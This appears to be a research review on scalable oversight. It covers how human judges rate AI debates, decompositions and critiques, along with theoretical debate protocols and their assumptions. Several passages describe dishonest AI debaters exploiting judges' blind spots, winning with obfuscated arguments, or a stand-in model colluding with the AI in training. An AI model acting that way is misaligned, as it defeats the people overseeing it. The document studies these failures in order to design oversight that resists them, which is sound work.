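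UK AISI recommends 2024 work by Bridgers and colleagues on combining human and AI ratings. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this subject that are much closer to real oversight than a maze is. Prolific crowdworkers and a fact-checking AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI did better overall, with 87.7 per cent of its verdicts correct. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it got 60.5 per cent right, while the majority vote of the human raters got 71.3 per cent. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

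They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than raters who had no help. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3 per cent against 71.3). When it was wrong, they did no worse. In a further experiment, human verdicts made with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. One explanation, under a model of effort, is that quoted evidence makes checking quicker, whereas a displayed verdict also lets the rater answer without checking.

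### From measurements to settings

A designer would start with a pilot study on questions with known answers. For each type of question and length of argument, the pilot would record judges' accuracy and how long they take. It would also vary the judges' pay to put a dollar value on the effort of a check. Suppose judges believe that the AI is wrong one time in five and that a check finds 60 per cent of errors. If half of them start checking once a missed error costs them $2, the effort of a check is worth about 0.2 × 0.6 × $2, or 24 cents, to the typical judge. Time alone is a poor measure of useful effort. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently make people more accurate.

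The designer would then choose the settings that minimize the combined loss from errors and time spent, and test them on new questions. The following examples use invented numbers and assume that a wrong verdict is as bad for the developer as losing 100 minutes of a judge's time.

The pilot might compare the following designs for a debate. Each design's score is the number of minutes plus 100 times the chance of a wrong verdict, and lower is better.

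| Rounds | Words per statement | Minutes | Wrong verdicts (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 150 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 150 | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 2 | 300 | 11 | 23 | 34 |

Three rounds of short statements give the best balance between judges' time and accuracy. Longer statements take more time and make judges slightly less accurate, perhaps because people begin to skim. We can use the same numbers to decide when to stop a debate early. Another round takes three minutes, so it is worthwhile only if we expect it to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than three percentage points. If judges who are 90 per cent sure after two rounds gain less than that from a third, their debates can end after two. Debates can also end after two rounds if the judge is still undecided and the pilot suggests that a third round rarely helps.

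If several judges rule on the same debate, the designer can also weight their verdicts by confidence. When the judges' errors are independent, the best weight is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is how often verdicts given with that level of confidence are right. Verdicts that are right 90 per cent of the time get a weight of 2.2, and those that are right 60 per cent of the time get 0.4, so it takes six hesitant judges to outvote one confident judge. The designer has to measure *a* in the pilot, because people who say they are 90 per cent sure may be right much less often.

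The main choice in decomposition is which claims to show the human judge. Suppose an AI splits a report into 20 claims and the judge has 30 minutes to review them.

| Type of claim | Claims | Chance of error (%) | Chance a check finds it (%) | Minutes per check | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 6 | 10 | 90 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic | 8 | 2 | 95 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cause and effect | 4 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 0.75 |
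| Expert forecast | 2 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |

The judge should check the quotations first and then the arithmetic. Together, these checks take 26 minutes and find about 0.7 of the 2.6 errors that such a report contains on average. The forecasts are the most likely to be wrong, but they come last because this judge can rarely tell when one is wrong, so they need a different judge or new evidence.

The table also shows when to split a claim further. If the AI can break each claim about cause and effect into two parts that take three minutes each, and the judge still finds half of the errors, the judge finds 1.25 errors per hour on these claims instead of 0.75. The judge should then check them before the arithmetic. Checking all the quotations and two of these claims takes exactly 30 minutes and finds about 0.8 errors. A judge with no time limit should stop when the rate falls below 0.6 errors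 per hour, because missing an error is as bad as spending another 100 minutes checking. The pilot also has to measure how well judges combine the answers, because they can get every part right and still draw the wrong conclusion.

A badly chosen confidence cut-off can leave the rater with almost nothing to decide. Shi and colleagues tested a version of decomposition in which the AI filled in the subanswers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96 per cent of the subanswers, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions the rater had none left to answer.

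For critiques, the designer must decide which ones to show. Suppose that a valid critique leads the judge to correct a wrong verdict 60 per cent of the time, an invalid one leads the judge to reject good work 20 per cent of the time, and considering either takes five minutes. If *v* is the chance that a critique is valid, the judge should see it when

60*v* − 20(1 − *v*) > 5

This means showing critiques in order of how likely they are to be valid, and stopping when the next one is less than 31 per cent likely. If hurried judges accept invalid critiques 50 per cent of the time, the cut-off rises to 50 per cent. Quoting the faulty line might cut the time a critique takes from five minutes to two, but for the careful judge this lowers the cut-off only from 31 to 28 per cent. With these numbers, the designer would gain more by helping judges to recognise bad critiques than by making critiques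 quicker to read.

### The closest existing proposals

No published oversight protocol appears to base its settings on a resource-rational model fitted to real judges. The closest is a theoretical protocol in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), in which a person tests an AI's claim with a series of small checks, such as comparing one entry in a conference schedule with the speakers' requirements. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

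Suppose a person does a check properly 90 per cent of the time, and a false claim passes a properly done check 20 per cent of the time. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake, so it passes one check with probability 0.28, two with 0.08 and three with 0.02. A true claim is sure to pass only if the person makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.9 for one check, 0.81 for two and 0.73 for three. If the designer wants to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and at least 80 per cent of true ones, the review should have two checks.

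Zhang and colleagues then make the person's reliability depend on effort:

chance of doing a check properly = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) × exp(−*ℓ*/*r*(*ξ*))

Here *e* is the effort spent on the check, *ξ* is the person's expertise, and *ℓ* is the mental load, meaning how much they must read and keep in mind. The functions *f* and *r* never fall as expertise rises, and *f* never falls as effort rises. When total effort is fixed, more checks mean less effort for each, so splitting a review into smaller checks helps only if the load of each check falls far enough. In one example, the longest acceptable review grew from four checks to ten as total effort rose from 20 to 180 units. Zhang and colleagues assumed these values rather than measuring them. In their simulations a second AI took the person's place, so the results do not show how reliable people are.

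*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) describes an assistant that learns what a user finds hard to evaluate while they work together. The user is more likely to accept a valuable change and less likely to accept one far from the current version, because larger changes take more effort to evaluate. In one example, a change of size *d* is worth *d* to the user but takes 0.5*d*² in effort to evaluate. The user accepts a change of size 2 half of the time. The assistant learns most about the effort required from a change of about size 3, which the user accepts less than one time in five. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted would never find this out. So far the method has worked only in simulations.

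Two other proposals use part of the same idea. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) has a person review an AI's work at the stages that minimise the sum of the harm from misaligned work and the burden of the reviews. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, applies a resource-rational formula to the AI's own moral decisions rather than to the judge's decisions.

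Developers can also model what a judge believes without modelling effort. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so the hand learned the wrong behaviour from their approval. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

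In the model, the judge's score is the sum of the features they believe an output has, each multiplied by how much they value it. Suppose a judge gives 10 points to a report they believe is correct and well referenced, and 2 points to one they believe is well referenced but wrong. The judge must value good references at 2 points and correctness at 8. If the first report turns out to be wrong, the developer can reduce its score from 10 to 2 without asking the judge again.

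This calculation fails if the judge believes that every well-referenced report is correct. The two features then always appear together, so we can't tell from the scores which one the judge values. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears when the judge's beliefs about the outputs they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They admit that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using AI models to build an approximation flexible enough to include the true beliefs.

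Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, could describe how well a debate judge tells true claims from false ones. The judge would rate the truth of every claim in the debate and their own confidence, then name a winner. The theory separates a judge's sensitivity from their willingness to accept claims. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

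where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 84 per cent of true claims and 16 per cent of false ones has a *d*′ of about 2. So does a judge who accepts 98 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. If half of all claims are true, the more cautious judge is right 84 per cent of the time and the more trusting one 74 per cent. The trusting judge can tell the claims apart equally well and needs only a higher bar for accepting them, perhaps through a larger penalty for accepting false ones.

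A related measure compares *d*′ with how well the judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones, and would help a designer set the weights. Neither measure includes effort, so a designer choosing the length of a debate would also have to find out how *d*′ changes with the time a judge spends.

### Would the model fit other judges?

Most of this evidence comes from crowd workers, and a model fitted to them may not describe a doctor or a security engineer. An expert needs less effort for many checks and finds more errors, but may also trust their first impression more. Crowd workers' performance can also change over time. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent as the group gained practice. Quoted evidence had helped them earlier but no longer did, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence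 now made them less accurate.

Settings can also fail to carry over to new tasks. Shi and colleagues fitted rules for choosing between human and AI answers by confidence, then tested them on new questions, including two sets of a kind not used in the fitting. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the rules that did best on the new questions were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than relying throughout on either the human or the AI, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with more than 420 participants, found a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone.

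Supporters can reply with Ho and Griffiths's argument that a resource-rational model is easier to adapt than one trained directly on data. But no experiment has yet compared such a model with a fitted cut-off on new judges. The objection is also weaker when crowd workers will be the protocol's actual judges, provided that the designer repeats the measurements as the workers gain experience.

### Questions with known answers

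Fitting a model of accuracy requires questions with known answers, but oversight is most needed where nobody knows the answer. A designer can use questions whose answers only the experimenters know, but good ones are scarce. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 collections of test questions and kept eight. Many of the others were too easy for AI models or relied on unvalidated AI grading.

A designer can measure some parts of the model without an answer key, such as reading time and what people would pay to avoid a check. The chance that a check finds an error is harder to measure. One solution is to plant errors in otherwise good work and count how many the judges find. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones an AI makes by itself, especially if training has taught the AI which errors judges miss.

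Planting many errors also changes how judges behave. UK AISI points out that a person who audits AI systems may see almost nothing but acceptable work, which makes it hard to stay attentive. In a pilot where half of the answers are wrong, judges have good reason to check, so they will be more careful than they would be in practice. The designer could make planted errors as rare as real ones, but would then need far more verdicts to measure how often judges catch them. If 1 per cent of answers contain an error, judges need to give about 10,000 verdicts to have 100 chances to catch one.

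AI judgements can supplement a limited number of human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates when a mixture of the two is a cheaper way to estimate a system's accuracy than human labels alone. The mixture is cheaper once a human label costs more than a certain amount, unless the AI's judgements are too unreliable to be worth using however much human labels cost. This reduces the cost of fitting a model, but somebody still has to be able to label the sample correctly.

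## The case for guarantees that assume little about the judge

A model fitted to judges describes how they responded to the arguments in a pilot study. An AI later trained on the judges' verdicts can discover arguments that were not in the pilot, and the model may be wrong about how judges will respond to them. Some researchers in theoretical computer science therefore try to do without a model. They treat the judge as a black box, or "oracle", that takes a short question and returns an answer. They count the questions a protocol puts to the oracle, assume some limit on the oracle's errors, and try to prove that an honest debater wins.

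A proof of this kind covers every strategy a dishonest debater could use, including ones nobody has thought of. It applies to a crowd worker and a surgeon alike, as long as both meet the assumption, and nobody has to know why either makes mistakes.

The approach comes from the study of interactive proofs. In the 1990s, theorists showed that a weak computer can check the work of a far more powerful one by questioning it. Those results require an exact description of the computation, but nobody has one for a person deciding whether a study is badly flawed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that the main theorems fail when part of the computation is a black box. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two AI systems compete.

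### Doubly-efficient debate

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, so if the search finds 300 studies, checking an AI's work in full could take 300 such judgements.

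With two debaters, the judge needs to make only one:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including what she predicts a person would say about each study.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier lines it depends on. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself. If all her steps are right, he has no error to point out. The judge checks only one step, even if the plan grows from 300 judgements to three million.

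The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. In the original proof by Irving and colleagues, an honest debater might have needed unlimited computing power. In this protocol, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Alice predicts, say, that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. She and Bob each pick a random number, and the two are combined so that neither controls the result. The combined number is then used to draw a "yes" with probability three quarters. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is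 close enough to her prediction. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises this as high as the designer wants.

The number of ratings needed to settle a dispute does not depend on the length of the plan, but it can be enormous. It depends on *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If every predicted share is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most *K* points. For the average opinion in a population, *K* is about 1. For the question of whether an odd number of people said "yes", it can be as large as the population. The formula for the number of ratings is

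*r* = 192 × *d*² × ln 100, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up

With *K* = 1, this comes to about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number, but the protocol as written compares shares to within 1/600. If opinion is evenly split, estimating a share that precisely with 95 per cent confidence takes about 350,000 ratings.

The protocol also treats the typical human answer as the truth. If most people think that a sound study is flawed, an honest Alice has to predict their mistake, and her conclusion will include it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

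### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument in which a person could check every step. For a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into parts and pursuing only one of them. But a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can easily find.

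Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the "prover", and Bob is an "estimator" who only gives probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely each answer is to be right. Alice's first reward is higher, on average, the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
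3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the gap, provided that she named its direction correctly. If she named the wrong direction, she loses the same amount.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

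Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. To profit, Alice has to find a subclaim for which 90 per cent is wrong. If she picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

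Bob can therefore beat an obfuscated argument without understanding it, but he can beat some good arguments in the same way. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, so that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works and Alice claims that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60, or one in four, would have to be wrong to take away her majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

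The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

The human answers only one short question per debate, but training takes many debates. The difference in average reward between honesty and lying shrinks with each level, so a developer needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to detect it, where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates. Each level must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

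The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on any given question. It also assumes that the human answers the last question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in those answers to future work.

### Debate Query Complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the problem and the debate combined, to guarantee that the honest debater can win. The debate can be any length.

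Suppose eight people have voted yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, and the question is whether the number of yes votes is odd. There are four, so it is even, but Alice says it is odd. She has to write down whether the count is odd or even after each vote from the second to the eighth. To end on "odd", she must get at least one of these entries wrong. She correctly writes "odd" after the fifth vote, then writes "odd" again after the sixth, which was a yes. Bob points to the sixth vote. The judge reads Bob's three-bit pointer, Alice's entry after the fifth vote, the sixth vote, and her entry after the sixth. An odd number plus one is even, so Alice loses.

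The judge has read six bits instead of eight. In general, for a calculation with *s* steps that each combine two values,

DQC ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

With about a thousand votes, the judge reads 13 bits, and with about a million, 23.

The main theorem extends this to much harder problems:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

Here *n* is the length of the problem in bits. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also gets a hint of reasonable length, which may depend on *n* but not on the particular problem. The problems in PSPACE/poly are the ones that debate can decide efficiently, and the theorem shows that the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of *n* for all of them. If all *n* bits matter to the answer, any judge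 must read at least log₂ *n* of them, so this number can't be reduced much further.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for an input of a million bits. The number is higher if checking the debate is itself a long calculation, and the formula gives 43 for one with a trillion steps. In both cases, most of the bits queried only identify where the judge should look. Software could find that location, leaving the person a single step to check.

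However, the judge in this theory is a fixed procedure with no opinions, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how the count changes when the debaters' computing power is limited and when some questions are about human values.

### Newer results and what they assume

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. For instance, if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would remove her majority. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim reached.

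If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her when most do not, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so a random pick among them has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, one debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 debates catch her 99 per cent of the time. That requires many human questions, but checking everything would take more than nine billion if there were 99 papers or subclaims at every level. Unlike prover-estimator debate, which works only on average, the protocol works for each individual question.

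Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity *ρ* at each of *d* levels, Bob and the judge together need on the order of *ρ*^*d* human answers, real or predicted, to catch errors reliably. They conclude that further progress will require relaxing the black-box assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but leave open whether some other relaxation would help. One option might be to assume some knowledge of which kinds of question judges answer reliably, though nobody has shown that this would lead to a better protocol.

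All these debates assume that one debater argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its checker questions a single AI and restores a saved copy of the AI's state before each question, so the AI can't remember earlier questions or adjust its answers to fit what it has already said.

The method works for calculations that are robust, meaning the result stays the same even if up to a certain fraction of the human answers change. The AI commits to a full list of predicted human answers and shows that they lead to its result. If the result is wrong, more than that fraction of the predictions must be wrong, so a small random sample will probably include one. When the fraction is 30 per cent, a random sample of 80 predictions has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing all the wrong ones.

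Guan and colleagues tested this with an image classifier in place of the human. The classifier identified a handwritten digit from six pixels at a time. Each result counted as a vote, and the calculation took the majority of up to 67 million votes. The checker needed between 74 and 80 of them. The researchers point out that it could have estimated this majority just as well by sampling votes without the AI's help. The method is meant for calculations that do more with the answers than take a majority, and they did not test it on those.

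The theory behind rewinding assumes that the oracle gives a fixed answer to each question, whatever came before. It therefore doesn't cover a judge who gets tired or whose answer depends on the previous question. Doubly-efficient debate allows answers to vary but assumes that they vary independently. Even then, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that ensuring a correct verdict does not constrain what else a debater conveys to the judge, or how the debater frames it.

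### When some human answers are wrong and nobody knows which

Robust calculations can tolerate some human error as well as some lying. The result is still right if people are wrong about no more than a permitted fraction of the calculation's questions. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a way to build the same tolerance into debate. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but assumes nothing about which ones.

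Alice again argues for a claim and Bob against it. Before the debate, Bob chooses at most a fraction *ε* of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If the assumption is true, Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't win with a false claim by exploiting human error. Bob can also abuse this power against a true claim, so Alice wins only if her argument holds for every possible set of errors of that size. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving was unsure how much of it would hold under realistic limits.

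Bob's set would usually be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff to his saved state every time and tests him on a random sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many. The weakness is that Cliff has to decide in advance how to treat questions that may come up only much later.

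A harder problem is deciding what *ε* is a fraction of. Suppose people misjudge 1 per cent of a million ordinary questions, which is 10,000 questions. A debate that asks a human judge 5,000 questions could in principle take all of them from those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong about every question in the debate, despite being 99 per cent accurate on ordinary questions. Training could push debaters towards such questions, because a dishonest debater wins more often where the judge is wrong.

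Bob's power to replace answers would stop Alice from winning this way, but it would also stop her from winning honestly. He could replace up to 10,000 answers, which is more than the whole debate contains. A commenter on the proposal gave an example. Suppose the debate is about whether one program ever stops running, and the human could answer that question for any program. Bob could replace every answer related to this program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs.

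The alternative is to measure *ε* over the questions that trained debaters actually ask. A 1 per cent error rate means 50 wrong answers in an average debate of 5,000 questions, and a well-supported argument might survive that. A developer can also observe these questions directly, whereas the full range of ordinary questions may be unknown. But people would have to be 99 per cent accurate on questions chosen by debaters who may benefit from confusing them. The average could also hide one very bad debate. In 100 debates of this length, a 1 per cent error rate allows 5,000 wrong answers, which could all fall in the same debate.

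### Finding out how often people are wrong

Participants in the discussion also asked how an experiment could measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. One participant suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. This would give a rough estimate if the researchers also knew which distribution of questions to sample from, but it would miss any mistake that the experts share with the judges.

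The other suggestion was to raise *ε* until the protocol stops doing useful work, and then lower it a little. This finds the largest error rate that the protocol can guard against while still doing useful work. People's real error rate may be higher, so the proof might still not apply to them.

Even with an answer key, a researcher would need to see judges answer about 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that they are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The researcher would also have to repeat the test as training changes the questions that debaters ask.

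Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI faced the same problem in 2025 when they sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that an AI company uses for its own research, in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument requires a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, evidence that the AI did not deliberately avoid trying some strategies during training, and good human input.

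Good human input means that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they receive. Random errors should cancel out during training, so the safety case focuses on systematic ones. It makes two separate claims, that people's systematic errors are limited and that an AI model standing in for those people adds only limited systematic errors of its own. The second claim could fail if the stand-in deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the AI in training.

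UK AISI proposes trial debates as evidence for the first claim. Researchers can check the judges' answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can verify. On those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either.

UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It tries to simplify the problem by excluding questions about values and focusing only on AI research, where it expects people to have fewer systematic biases. It also suggests giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. All of these measures require evidence about how people judge.

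### What a question costs

Bounding how often people err requires less knowledge of psychology than fully modeling their effort. Researchers have to show that people are wrong no more than a certain fraction of the time, but they don't have to predict when or explain why. If they could establish such a bound for the questions that debaters ask, it would be a better basis for a proof than a detailed model that fits only the pilot study.

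The number of human questions is a less useful measure because it ignores how much time and effort each question takes. Deciding whether an odd number plus one is even takes a second, while deciding whether a clinical trial has a clear methodological flaw may take an expert an hour, but each counts as one question in doubly-efficient debate. The theory also makes no distinction between the first and last answers in a long session, although Jain and colleagues found that raters' accuracy changed as they gained practice.

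Designers who make the questions easier usually have to ask more of them, so always asking easy questions doesn't avoid the issue. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the debaters keep splitting claims until a person can judge one directly, and someone has to decide when that is. Suppose the designer stops after five levels, with *ρ* = 4, and each final question takes four minutes. Catching a liar 99 per cent of the time then takes about 4,700 questions, or a little over 300 hours. A sixth level would make each question simpler but raise the number to about 18,900, so it would save time only if the simpler questions took less than a minute each.

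The extra level might still be worthwhile if people make fewer mistakes on simpler questions. To find out, the designer has to measure how judges' time and accuracy change with the size of a question, which is also the first step in fitting a model of effort.

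## The case for changing who judges

Developers who model a judge's effort or put a bound on the judge's errors still rely on the same judge. They could instead put each debate before several people, keep only the people who judge well, or use AI models, which read quickly and don't get tired. Supporters of this approach don't need to know why any one person makes mistakes, as long as the other judges make different ones.

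### Debate by jury

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) warns that debaters can aim their arguments at the judge's blind spots. For example, a debater who learns that a judge never thinks about passports can win with the same trick every time. Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate, so that exploiting one juror's blind spot gains only one vote. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata also argue for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026).

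Suppose each of three jurors is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three jurors are right or exactly two of them are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. If *p* is 0.4, it comes to 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. A jury does better than a single member on questions most people get right, and worse on questions most people get wrong.

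Real debates will include both questions that people usually get right and questions that they usually get wrong. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time on six questions out of ten, and 40 per cent of the time on the other four. A single judge is then right 70 per cent of the time. A jury of three, deciding by majority vote, is right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent if each juror independently had a 70 per cent chance of being right on every question. The jurors tend to be wrong together on the hard questions, so their votes add less information. If training leads debaters to argue only about the hard questions, the jury will be right 35.2 per cent of the time and a single judge 40 per cent.

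Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. If the errors of any two jurors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* jurors carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. In the example *ρ* is about 0.29, so three jurors are worth 1.9. However many jurors the developer adds, the effective number stays below 1/*ρ*, which here is 3.5. Voudouris accepts this condition. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and combining the votes of people who share a bias can amplify the error.

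The voting rule also matters. In the earlier example of checking an AI's answer, a judge who made the check found 40 per cent of errors and never raised a false alarm. A jury of three such judges that needs two objections to reject an answer catches 35.2 per cent of errors. If one objection is enough, it catches 78.4 per cent. But real judges raise false alarms. If each juror wrongly objects to one good answer in ten, a jury that acts on a single objection will reject 27 per cent of good answers.

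### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested single judges and juries with 507 participants. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. A separate group questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate.

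| Who judged, and what they saw | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| One person, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Majority vote of three, debate | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The gains were statistically significant for single judges who answered the same question again and for both kinds of vote. Of the 92 single judges in the main debate condition, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 changed the other way. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 among people who read a debate. The two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine percentage points, which could be chance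 with so few people, so the changes of mind are better evidence for debate.

Most of the improvement in the voting rows comes from the debate, not the jury. After running three experiments, Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate. About 59 per cent of individuals in those experiments were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly the groups' rate. Weighting votes by confidence, which UK AISI lists as an open research question, raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47.

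Groups also did much worse when most of their members shared a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues had asked participants about each topic in general, for example whether anyone has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true general belief chose the right statement 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for groups in which most members held the false one. The 42 per cent was a large improvement on 19 per cent before the debate, but still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

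Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but this could be due to chance.

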